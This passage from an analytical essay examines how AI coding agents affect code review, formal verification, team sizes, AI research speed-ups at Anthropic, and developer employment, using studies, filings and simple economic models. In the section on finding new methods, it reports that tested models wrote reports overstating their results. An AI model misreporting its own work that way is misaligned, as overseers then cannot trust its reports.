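The content of the comments hints at where the gaps are. More than 95% of agents' comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects. When people reviewed code that other people had written, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, for example by asking why a change removed a particular component. By asking such questions, a reviewer can learn that the invoice export leaves out old cancelled invoices on purpose. People also used 4–6% of their comments to pass on knowledge about the project, which is one reason companies review code.

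Another weakness is that the reviewer may share the author's mistakes. In the same study, 94% of the conversations in which agents reviewed agent-written code involved an agent reviewing its own work. Suppose an agent leaves a serious defect in 10 of every 100 changes. An independent reviewer who catches 70% of defects leaves 3. But if half the defects come from misreading the request, and the reviewer misreads it the same way, the reviewer catches only 70% of the other half and leaves 6.5. Further reviews by the same agent would still leave at least 5.

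The human review that agents would replace is also weaker than it sounds. Agents wrote 72% of the comments on the agent-written pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, and 28% of the comments from people were instructions to the agent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites research finding that people trust AI suggestions too readily and judge code by whether it looks plausible or passes its tests. So an AI reviewer has a lower standard to meet, but a quick human approval after an automated review also adds little protection.

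Agents can also take over some of the author's work in code review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that one system turned up to 31% of reviewers' comments into working code changes. Reviewing agents have presumably improved since late 2025.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal verification is a kind of check that nobody has to repeat. Someone states precisely what a program must always do, a person or an AI writes a mathematical proof that it does, and a small program called a proof checker goes through every step. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that this suits AI well because if a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

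Until recently, formal verification took too much work for almost everyone. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Some of those bugs had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). No team could review that much text, but the proofs don't need human review.

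The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. The new proofs cover every input up to a set size, whereas this kind of testing covers only the inputs tried. They show, for example, that a test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error, which happens when a program reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. Attackers often exploit such errors.

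These proofs apply only to test programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V, a chip design that few servers use. They don't cover larger inputs or any part of a library that the test program never calls. Most importantly, they don't establish that a library gives the right answers. For example, an invoice export could be free of memory errors and still show one customer another customer's invoices.

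Claude could try to prove that the code never shows invoices to the wrong person, but someone would first have to write down the rule for who may see them, including whether an accountant who works for two customers may see both sets. The rule might be five lines long and the code 2,000, so checking the rule takes much less reading. If the rule is wrong, though, the proof guarantees the wrong behaviour. Formal verification can remove much of the work of reading code, but it makes getting the requirements right more important.

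Theorem thinks people can write some of these rules once and reuse them indefinitely. The company's prototype, described in *lf-lean*, translates material between two languages for writing proofs, and one general definition of a faithful translation covers every case. Theorem reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification. The approach should also work for jobs like making a program faster without changing what it does, since "correct" means the same thing every time. But each new feature needs its own decisions before anyone can prove anything about it, because a rule about who may see invoices doesn't help with the online shop's cancel button.

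### Whole jobs

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an AI can complete a job from start to finish. It contains 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as game development, architecture, video and data analysis. Each consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the result a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

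An agent gets the brief and the files. Trained evaluators compare its result with the professional's and give it one of three grades: worse than the professional's and unacceptable to a reasonable client, as good and acceptable, or better. The automation rate is the share of projects that get either of the top two grades. The evaluators grade by hand because Mazeika and colleagues found that work could meet every point on a checklist and still be unprofessional. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

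When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, running with stronger supporting software. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The higher success rate can save a client time even though the agent still fails at most jobs. Suppose a client always tries the agent first, spends an hour judging the result, and hires a professional if it isn't good enough. At a 2.5% success rate, the median job takes 12.2 hours of human time on average, compared with 11.5 hours for a professional alone. At 41.3% it takes about 7.8 hours, a third less than the professional alone. Trying the agent first saves time once the success rate passes about 9%, or one hour divided by 11.5.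 This assumes that long jobs succeed as often as short ones and that an hour is enough to spot a failure. Spotting one may take a client longer than it took the evaluators, who had a professional's version to compare with.

The index also measures how much less the whole set of projects would cost if the buyer used the cheapest acceptable version of each. This measure leaves out the cost of finding out which versions are acceptable.

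A more basic limit of the index as evidence about software is that Mazeika and colleagues chose projects whose brief and files contained everything needed to finish the work, so the requirements were already settled. They left out projects that needed interaction with people. They also left out back-end development, the part of software that runs on a company's servers, because their evaluation website couldn't display it well. An agent that scores 41.3% has shown it can often complete a wide range of work from a clear brief. The invoicing company would still need someone to write the brief and someone to fit the result into the existing product.

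### AI developers as a test case

If AI is removing the limits on the steps after coding, the effect should appear first at the companies that make AI. Their staff know the tools well and can use the newest ones, and much of their work can be scored.

In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae. It also reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates a much smaller speedup in model improvement, with the company's models getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

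METR staff spent eleven weeks assessing how fast Anthropic is improving its models, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews with employees. METR's main measure, an index of benchmark results, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and its tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

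Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public estimate in August put the speed-up from AI lower, at "not yet by a factor of 2", although METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

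The figure of 45 measures code per engineer, including code for products and internal tools, whether or not anybody benefits from it. The figure of 2 measures how fast the whole company's models improve, which also depends on computing power, on the results of experiments that take time to run, and on choosing the right experiments. A 45-fold rise in code therefore doesn't imply that progress should be 45 times as fast.

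Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, estimated how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce more code. At the time, Anthropic reported 8 times as much merged code per contributor as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up only coding, and that people divide their time sensibly between coding and other work. If coding and other work are moderately good substitutes (σ = 1, in the notation of the model with six steps), a researcher's total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

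When code has grown eightfold, the result barely changes with other values of σ. If other work can't easily replace code, researchers move their hours out of coding, so eight times as much code implies a very large speed-up per hour of coding, which frees a lot of time. If other work can easily replace code, they spend more hours coding, so some of the extra code comes from those hours. The two effects almost cancel at eightfold growth but not at 45-fold growth, as the table shows, using Kwa's formulas for both columns.

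| How easily code replaces other work (σ) | Researcher's output, with 8 times the code | Researcher's output, with 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 2.83 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 | 2.91 times | 12.2 times |

Kwa also uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55, because computing power matters too. Eight times the code then makes research 1.77 times as fast, and 45 times the code makes it between 2 and 4 times as fast. METR's estimate is near the bottom of that range. That fits a company where code and other work are complements, so a large increase in code speeds up progress on the models much less, or one where much of the new code has little value.

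Kwa discusses that possibility at length. AI code may be longer for the same function. If it is 1.83 times as long, a rough estimate from METR's first trial, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain in output to about twofold. Researchers also build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project, and some may write more code because it has become fun. The jump from 8 to 45 may also partly reflect a different baseline or way of counting.

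Even so, the Anthropic evidence is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the coordination argument, in which other work is a strict bottleneck. In that case, sensible researchers in Kwa's model would at most double their code, because more would be useless. With σ at 0.3, close to the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues fitted to autocomplete, an eightfold rise in code would require coding to be about 114 times as fast and researchers to spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. So either code can replace other work more easily at an AI company than on GitHub, or Anthropic's engineers write a lot of code of little value. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

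### Finding something new

Agents do less well when the task is to come up with a new idea. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to work with. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so they weren't really inventing it.

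The AI company Prime Intellect got a similar result when it had agents improve a measurable score without internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The techniques that worked best all resembled published ones.

These tests are more consistent with METR's findings than they appear, because METR measured progress at a company where people and AI work together, while Epoch AI tested models alone. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw signs that this could change soon. Most software doesn't require an invention. The invoicing feature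 is similar to things agents have seen many times, so their failure to invent a training method is weak evidence that they can't build it.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in the incremental work between major breakthroughs. But if one of those decisions is which method to pursue for the next three months, it may matter more than all the others combined.

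### What would be left for people

Even if agents' reviews, tests and finished jobs become as reliable as a good colleague's, somebody still has to choose what the software is for. When finance and sales want different things, an agent might predict who will win the argument, but that doesn't give it the right to decide. The company could give an agent that right, and probably will for small matters, but doing so means deciding that the outcome doesn't matter enough for a person to choose it.

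Accepting responsibility for work is separate from checking it. A finance director signs accounts without recalculating every line because they have reason to trust the people and controls behind them. A manager could likewise approve an agent's change in a minute instead of 8 hours if the agent has a good record or the change comes with a proof. The manager would still be responsible if customers' invoices leaked. An agent can't pay compensation or lose its job, so customers and courts will look for a person or company to hold responsible.

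Permission is the hardest of these to speed up, because someone outside the team often has to give it. The shop's owner can let agents release page layout changes without asking, but require a manager's approval for anything that affects refunds. These rules need to be worked out only once, and they save time on every later change. But a bank that buys the invoicing software may insist that its own security staff approve each new way of exporting data, and its supplier's faster coding gives it no reason to hurry.

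Setting aims, approving the work and giving permission might take people few hours. If they spent 8 hours on these tasks and agents did the rest of the invoicing feature, it would take a twelfth of the original work. The calendar time could shrink much less, because people will build more features when each one is cheaper, and each one brings questions for the same few people. Once those people have little time to spare, their backlog grows much faster than their workload, as it does for code reviewers.

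## Team size and the division of work

If agents do more of the work on a feature, a company can keep its team and build more, or build the same amount with fewer people. In 2026 several large companies planned for smaller teams. Whether that makes sense depends on how large a team can usefully get and how many people a given job needs, and cheaper coding affects these differently.

### A model of the best size

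Suppose each of n people produces p units of work a week, and each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs among them loses c units to coordination. The team's output is then

pn − cn(n−1)/2

The nth person to join a team adds p units of output but forms n − 1 new pairs, each of which reduces output by c units, so the team gains p − c(n − 1). Output is therefore greatest near n = p/c + 1/2. If p is 10 and c is 1, the team gains one unit from the tenth person and nothing from the eleventh.

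Suppose AI doubles p. If c stays at 1, the most productive team is about twice as large, because each newcomer produces more and reduces colleagues' output by no more than before. But if colleagues have to understand every change, twice as many changes could also double c, leaving the best team size unchanged.

| | p | c | Most productive size | People needed for a job of 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
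| Before AI | 10 | 1 | 10 or 11 | 5 |
| AI doubles output only | 20 | 1 | 20 or 21 | 3 |
| AI doubles output and coordination | 20 | 2 | 10 or 11 | 3 |

In both cases, a fixed job takes fewer people with AI. Before AI, five people produce exactly 40 units a week. With AI, two people produce slightly less than that, 39 or 38 units, and three can produce more. An executive who expects smaller teams is therefore assuming that the company has a fixed amount of software to build.

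The most profitable team size also depends on pay, since a company won't hire a tenth person to gain one unit. If each person costs as much as 5 units are worth, profit is highest with five or six people before AI. When p and c both double, the most profitable size rises to eight, because each person produces more for the same pay. If the price of software then halves, it returns to five or six.

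Doubling p is a strong assumption. In the invoicing example, doubling the speed of authoring makes the whole job only 1.18 times as fast. With p at 11.8 instead of 20, the 40-unit job needs four people.

The model also treats people as interchangeable, so output per person is always highest for someone working alone. It leaves out specialist knowledge, which is why teams form in Becker and Murphy's account, and the benefit of having a second person who can check the work and cover absences. The value of c isn't fixed either, because a team that divides its code well has less to discuss, and agents that answer routine questions could lower c further.

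### One engineer in place of four

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, that came close to a team of one. A single engineer built a digital signature service with four AI agents in three sprints, in August and September 2025. The bank had planned on four people and six three-week sprints. One agent drafted requirements and another wrote specifications. The engineer closely supervised a third on the business rules and let the fourth work alone on routine parts such as connections to other systems.

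The engineer accepted 90% of the AI's code without structural changes, and testers found one defect before release. Staffing cost R$60,000 instead of the planned R$492,000, and the AI tools cost an estimated R$5,000 to R$7,000.

The project took 9 person-weeks instead of the planned 72, but nobody knows whether a team of four would have kept to that plan. Hours per unit of complexity fell from 8.93 on the same team's earlier projects to 2.2 on this one. That is a 75% reduction, although the paper reports 51%, and it makes the gain fourfold instead of eightfold. The bank's complexity score also favours front-end work, which made up more of the later sprints. Neither comparison counts the hours of people outside the team, such as the accessibility specialist who signed off each feature.

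Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute much of the saved time to fewer hand-offs. Questions that would have gone to an architect or a security specialist, and taken days, took minutes with an agent. Hand-offs outside the team did not get faster. Even as the engineer's output rose, work items still took 15 to 20 days to get through the bank's process because they waited for test windows and sign-offs.

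The study covers a single project without a control group, and bank staff co-wrote it, so its account of when the arrangement works is probably more useful than its numbers. The engineer had eight years' experience, four of them with the bank's systems, and could tell when the AI was wrong. The work was well specified and followed established patterns. Vilas Boas and colleagues think extra people remain valuable when a company is still debating what to build, when nobody knows the field, when a failure would do great damage, or when a service has to run for years.

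They also concluded that one person is too few, because the project would have stalled if the engineer had left. They would prefer two engineers who share a product strategist with other teams, though they haven't tested this. In the model, the second engineer adds only one pair of people who must coordinate, so protecting against a departure requires little extra coordination.

Other evidence for very small teams is weaker. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) reports, from its authors' experience rather than a measurement, that three or four people were enough to build and deploy systems of AI agents. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet validated a new standard form of team and that tiny teams with swarms of agents are still a hypothesis.

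### What companies announced and what they did

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, was early to tie hiring to what AI can do. In an April 2025 memo, its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told teams to show why AI couldn't do the work before asking for more people. The rule limits hiring but doesn't set a team size.

*The rise of the Silicon Valley player-coach* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the crypto exchange Coinbase went further in May 2026, cutting 14% of its staff, about 700 people, and replacing "pure managers" with managers who also do the team's work. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive, partly blamed a downturn in the crypto market, so AI doesn't explain all the cuts. A memo quoted by Bankless also announced experiments with "one person teams", in which one employee is engineer, designer and product manager.

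In a June interview, Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong said that the company's teams had shrunk from about ten people to between two and four, and that some had one person working with ten agents, according to Wallstreetcn's *Coinbase CEO：AI造出超级程序员，1个人配10个AI上班*. He also said that the best engineers complete a hundred pull requests a week. In a 40-hour week, that is an average of 24 minutes of an engineer's time for each one, including describing the task and checking the result. Team size and the number of pull requests don't measure whether customers got more.

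Meta considered the largest change. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that executives explored cutting many teams by up to 60% and having agents do much of the work. They planned one round of layoffs and transfers in May 2026 and another in November. Hours before the May layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta still cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its staff, and that it transferred another 7,000 employees to AI work that week. The Reuters reporters didn't find out why Zuckerberg had changed his mind, though by then employees were in open revolt. Meta told Reuters that it had never planned to lay off 60% of all its staff, and that the scenarios concerned particular units and included transfers.

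The company's internal figures suggest another reason for caution. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, gives the changes over a year:

| At Meta, over one year | Change |
|---|---|
| Changes to internal code | +220% |
| New or updated features reaching users | +36% |
| Large incidents and possible data leaks | +40% |
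| Time spent fixing them | +70% |

The gap between the first two rows is close to the one Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub, where commits rose by about 180% and releases by 30%. The rise in features also allows a rough check on the plan. If AI caused the whole 36% rise and the number of staff barely changed that year, Meta could have built the old number of features with 74% of its people (1 ÷ 1.36). That would justify cutting about a quarter of them, or fewer after counting the extra time spent on incidents. After a 60% cut, each remaining person would have to deliver 2.5 times as many features to match the old total.

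Some teams lost 30–40% of their people and struggled with the workload, according to Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*. Meta had moved some key engineers to producing training data for AI, so the teams also lost those engineers' knowledge of the systems. The model leaves out this second loss because it assumes that any five people can replace any other five. On a real team, losing the one person who understands the payment code can do more harm than losing three others.

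Snap, Block, Amazon and Oracle also linked cuts or reorganisations to AI, according to LeadDev, which publishes news and research for engineering managers. Very small teams still seem to be the exception. The research firm Gartner estimates that 15% of organisations used smaller engineering teams at scale in 2026 and forecasts that 60% will by 2029 (Davison, 2026, *‘Tiny teams’ the future of software engineering*). Gartner also expects demand for engineers to grow overall, as the model predicts if companies use the savings to start more projects.

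### Managers and product managers

If teams of ten become teams of three and each keeps its own manager, the company has a manager for every three people, which gives it a reason to put more people under each manager. Coinbase now wants 15 or more people per leader. Meta has an AI engineering team with 50 people per manager, twice the usual outer limit, according to Zillman (2026), in *Meta’s new AI team has 50 engineers per boss*.

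Most companies have changed much less. Harter's *Span of Control*, which uses data from the polling firm Gallup, found that the average number of people reporting to a manager across all US industries rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. But the median stayed at five or six, and the higher average was largely due to a small increase in teams of 25 or more. LeadDev's *Engineering Leadership Report 2026*, a survey of 600 engineering leaders, found that 22% had seen the number of management jobs fall and 19% had seen it rise.

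The evidence is clearer that leaders are doing technical work again. In the LeadDev survey, 37% said they did more hands-on technical work than a year earlier, up from 25% in the 2025 survey. Even among managers of other managers, the share rose from 18% to 25%. James Stanier, chief technology officer at the software company Nordhealth, says AI has made this easier, especially for prototypes and internal tools.

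Managers who write code have less time to manage a large team. Harter reports that managers who spend more than 40% of their time on their own work are less engaged, and that the gap widens as their teams grow. He also recommends giving each person 15 to 30 minutes of useful feedback every week, which takes 1.5 to 3 hours for a team of six, 3.75 to 7.5 hours for a team of 15, and 12.5 to 25 hours for a team of 50. In the LeadDev survey, 45% of respondents were working longer hours than a year earlier, so some teams may be producing more with fewer people partly by working longer.

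de Moll (2026), in *Long live the engineering manager*, argues that companies can remove layers of management without removing the dependencies between people. AI can automate status updates, but coaching and alignment are growing faster than AI can take them over. The model's pairs show why. Fifteen developers form 105 pairs, and a manager who knows what everyone is doing can replace many of those conversations with 15. If the manager is busy coding, the developers have to talk to each other again, or find out too late that their changes conflict.

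Faster coding should also change the number of product managers a company needs for each developer. Suppose a product manager spends 12 hours on a typical feature and the developers spend 60. One product manager can keep five developers busy. If AI halves the developers' time, the same product manager can keep only two and a half busy. To keep all five busy, the company must hire more product managers, speed up decisions about what to build, or let developers make more of those decisions. Coinbase's merged roles give developers more of these decisions. In the arrangement that Vilas Boas and colleagues prefer, several pairs of engineers share one strategist and make more of the decisions themselves after the early planning.

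### Who gains more from AI

The best way to divide work between senior and junior developers depends on whom AI helps more, and the evidence seems contradictory. In *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science*, Daniotti et al. (2026) found gains only among experienced developers. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions. Its examples of human code came mainly from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To create the AI examples, they had one AI model describe each human-written function and another write a new version from the description. They then applied the classifier to code that about 160,000 developers contributed to open-source projects from 2019 to 2024.

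One study estimated that by the end of 2024, AI wrote 29% of US developers' Python functions. It compared each developer's output across quarters, allowing for trends that affected everyone. Going from no AI to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. The increase was 6.2% for senior developers, and there was no significant effect for early-career developers. Yet people new to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% among the most experienced.

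Junior developers gained the most in the Copilot experiments that Cui and colleagues ran. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, the least active developers gained much more from synchronous agents than the most active did.

The studies conflict partly because they define experience differently. Daniotti et al. measured it by years on GitHub, Cui and colleagues by seniority and time at the company, and Demirer and colleagues by recent activity. By the last measure, a chief technology officer who hasn't written code for years and starts again with an agent counts as inactive, but is not a beginner. The same number of extra commits is also a larger percentage increase for someone who starts with fewer. If the least active developers make one commit a week and the most active make 20, the increases of 217% and 62% that Demirer and colleagues found are about 2 and 12 extra commits a week.

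Junior developers at companies may also get more help than newcomers to open-source projects. At a company, a junior gets clearly defined tasks, and a senior colleague corrects the result. Pull request counts attribute the work to the junior and leave out the colleague's time. Daniotti et al. suggest that experienced developers are quicker to spot mistakes in AI code. So AI could help juniors produce more where someone else checks their work, and help seniors more where developers have to check their own.

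Juniors may have gained something even though the estimated effect for them was not significant. The classifier's mistakes push the estimates towards zero, and the estimates rose substantially when the researchers corrected for these errors. The data also end before agents became common.

How much a team gains from adding a junior developer depends heavily on whether AI raises the junior's output as much as the seniors'. Suppose five senior developers each produce 10 units, a junior produces 8, and each pair of developers loses 1 unit to coordination, half of it from following each person's changes. The junior is in five pairs, so the team gains 3 units. If AI doubles everyone's output and the loss per pair, the team gains 6. If it doubles only the seniors' output, the junior still produces 8 units, but each of the five pairs loses 1.5 because there are twice as many senior changes to follow,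 so the team gains only half a unit.

### Learning with AI, and who trains reviewers

That calculation covers only what a junior produces this week, but companies also hire juniors to have senior developers later. Juniors may learn less if AI does the work. In an Anthropic study published in January 2026 and described in Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, software engineers solved a task using a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. Those with AI help were slightly faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On a quiz about the library afterwards, they scored 17% lower than those without AI.

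The gap was widest on debugging questions, which is a problem for training reviewers, because much of a reviewer's job is finding faults in code they didn't write. But a quiz right after one task can't show whether the gap lasts. People who asked the AI questions, instead of only having it write code, generally did better. This suggests that using AI can also help people learn, though people who ask questions may be more interested in learning to begin with.

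Junior developers also learn from colleagues, and several of the changes above reduce that contact. Agents now do many of the small, clear tasks on which beginners used to make mistakes and get corrections. Fortune (2026) reports that coaching and mentoring are among the first things managers drop when they have twelve people instead of six. Hoffmann and colleagues found that open-source developers with Copilot worked more on their own. Scientific American notes that this may remove another way for beginners to build skills and contacts.

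In the LeadDev survey, 84% of engineering leaders thought AI tools would have a negative impact on junior developers. But when asked how AI was most affecting their approach to talent, 49% chose training existing engineers to work with AI and only 4% chose supporting the development of juniors. Respondents could apparently pick only one answer, so some of the others may support juniors too.

Companies have a financial reason to neglect training junior developers. A developer can take general skills to another employer, so the company that pays for the training may not get the benefit. Juniors used to repay part of the cost early by doing simple coding at lower pay. If an agent does that work for a few dollars, the company has to treat more of a junior's pay as an investment. The senior developer's time is a smaller expense, since two hours a week for five years comes to about 460 hours, or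 a quarter of a working year.

The damage from training too few developers would take years to appear. Suppose a company has ten developers who know its systems well enough to review changes, one leaves each year, and a replacement takes five years to train. If the company stops taking on trainees today, those already in training will fill the gaps for about five years, and then the number of reviewers will fall by one a year. If it restarts training only then, the first new reviewers will be ready five years later, when only five of the ten are left to teach and review. Five may be enough if agents can do most of the reviewing by then, but the company has to decide whether to keep training people before it knows that.

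## Demand for software and the jobs of developers

A company that needs fewer people to build each feature can employ fewer developers or build more features. Across the economy, the outcome depends largely on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, written ε, the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1%.

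### When higher productivity adds jobs

Suppose AI lets an hour of work produce m times as much software, and sellers cut their prices to 1/m of what they were. Customers then buy m^ε times as much. Each unit of software takes 1/m of the hours it used to, so the total hours worked change by a factor of

m^ε ÷ m = m^(ε−1)

When ε is 1, the extra sales use up exactly the hours that AI saves. Total hours fall when ε is below 1 and rise when it is above 1.

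| Output per hour | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | −9% | 0% | +10% |
| 1.46 times as much | −17% | 0% | +21% |

The larger gain, 1.46, is the main estimate for pull requests at the company with the doubling target, so it is probably too high for finished software. The smaller gain is close to the 1.18 that the invoicing example gives when authoring takes half as long.

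The formula's most important assumption is that the price of software falls by the same percentage as the hours needed to produce it. The price may fall less, because software companies also pay for servers, sales and the AI itself, and because a seller with few competitors can keep some of the saving as profit. When an hour produces 1.46 times as much, each unit of software takes 32% fewer hours. At an ε of 1.5, total hours rise by 21% if the price also falls by 32%, but fall by 11% if the price falls by only 16%.

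The formula also assumes that ε stays the same as software gets cheaper, that quality doesn't change, and that every hour of work gains equally from AI. It covers hours of work rather than the number of people employed, so total hours could rise while companies stop hiring beginners.

Many companies write software for their own use. This software has no price, but the same reasoning applies to the cost of each project. The invoicing company, for example, built its internal page only when the work took 2 hours instead of 20. The more projects like this a company has waiting, the higher its ε.

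### How elastic the demand for software is

Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, argues that demand for software has been elastic (ε > 1) for decades. From 2003 to 2025, US software output per developer rose 150% after inflation, or about 4% a year. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so companies needed more developers even though each unit of software took less work. Productivity growth has risen from 3.9% a year to 6.0% since ChatGPT appeared, but Bessen regards the recent figures as only suggestive because the period is so short.

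Bessen gives no figure for ε. It would be a little over 2 if lower prices had caused all the growth in output and prices had fallen in step with productivity. But people also bought more software because of smartphones, faster internet connections and higher incomes. If these changes had raised demand by 5% a year at unchanged prices, ε would be just under 1, and higher productivity on its own would have slightly reduced developers' hours. Growth figures alone can't show how much of the growth came from lower prices.

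The elasticity of demand can also change over time. During the 19th century, machines removed most of the labor from making cloth. The price fell so far, and people bought so much more, that textile employment kept growing for over a century. By the mid-20th century, people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and lower prices no longer increased sales much. Employment in steel and cars also grew for decades before it stopped growing. Some software may already be near that point, since the surge of new apps hardly increased total use of new apps. But consumer apps are a poor guide to how much software companies would commission if it cost less.

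Bessen sees no reason why a 50% gain in productivity would reduce employment when a 150% gain did not. One difference is that the earlier gain came more slowly, over 22 years, which gave people time to invent new uses for software. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, think extra demand is more likely in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop products. Developers could therefore lose work at first even if ε is eventually above 1.

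A steady number of jobs can also hide the effect of a technology. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, give the example of bank tellers, whose numbers in the United States stayed roughly flat from 1980 while cash machines took over much of their work. Banks opened more branches, partly because each one was cheaper to run. But if tellers had kept their share of bank jobs, their numbers would have grown a great deal.

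### The number of jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, recommend testing predictions about AI and jobs on software engineering, the profession where AI is most capable. Bessen counted a record 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, quote lower official figures from a survey of employers, with 1,687,890 software developers in 2025 and another 92,230 people with the older title of computer programmer. Bessen's number probably comes from a survey of households, which includes the self-employed and relies on people's descriptions of their own jobs.

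Crane and Soto studied a wider group they call coders, who work in the occupations for which programming is most important, including web developers and database administrators. They used the official household survey to follow these occupations, which made up about 3.7% of US employment in 2022. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards. In the industries with the most coders, growth fell from about 6% a year to roughly zero.

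To find out whether coders just work in industries that slowed down, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same share of them. Suppose 100 coders work at software firms and 100 at banks. If the rest of the staff grows by 4% at the software firms and not at all at the banks, the benchmark is 204 coders. If there are only 200, the shortfall of four is due to something about coding rather than to growth in the industries.

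Coder employment was already falling by about 1% a year relative to this benchmark before ChatGPT, and it fell by about 4% a year afterwards. The difference adds up to roughly 500,000 coding jobs over three years. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs, because many of these people would have found other work, some of it probably involving code, and a more productive economy can create jobs elsewhere.

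As a check, they repeated the analysis for the occupations least exposed to AI and mostly found no slowdown. When they made the group of coders about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half lost statistical significance. The timing is also unclear. The gap widened noticeably only in mid-2024, but a statistical test for sudden changes found a break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release.

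Bessen's figures and Crane and Soto's can both be right. If the number of software developers rose by 400,000 while the whole group of coders grew by about 1% a year, the other coding jobs must have shrunk by around 200,000. Some of that decline may be a change of job title, because companies have been retitling "programmers" as "developers" for decades.

A shortfall of 3% a year leaves about 9% fewer jobs after three years. The formula gives that result if ε is 0.5 and an hour of work produces 1.2 times as much, or if ε is about 0.76 and an hour produces 1.46 times as much. It also gives 9% fewer hours if productivity rises by a tenth and prices don't fall at all, whatever ε is. Job numbers alone therefore aren't enough to determine the elasticity, even if AI caused the whole shortfall.

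Job advertisements fell much more sharply than employment. According to Crane and Soto, advertisements for software developers on Indeed fell by more than 50% over 2022 and 2023, then stayed mostly flat and had recently risen slightly. Advertisements measure how many people companies want to hire, so they can halve while employment keeps rising. They may also have become less reliable, since AI makes them easy to write and employers may advertise some jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

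Office work more broadly shows a similar change. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), employment in the main white-collar sectors in the United States has fallen since late 2022, after growing steadily in the 2010s. The institute counts information, finance and insurance, and professional and business services among these sectors. Together they account for over 40% of US GDP, and their output has kept growing.

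The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, attributes the job losses to companies correcting their pandemic hiring, simplifying their operations and automating work, including with AI. The losses began about two years before coding agents became common, so agents can't have started them.

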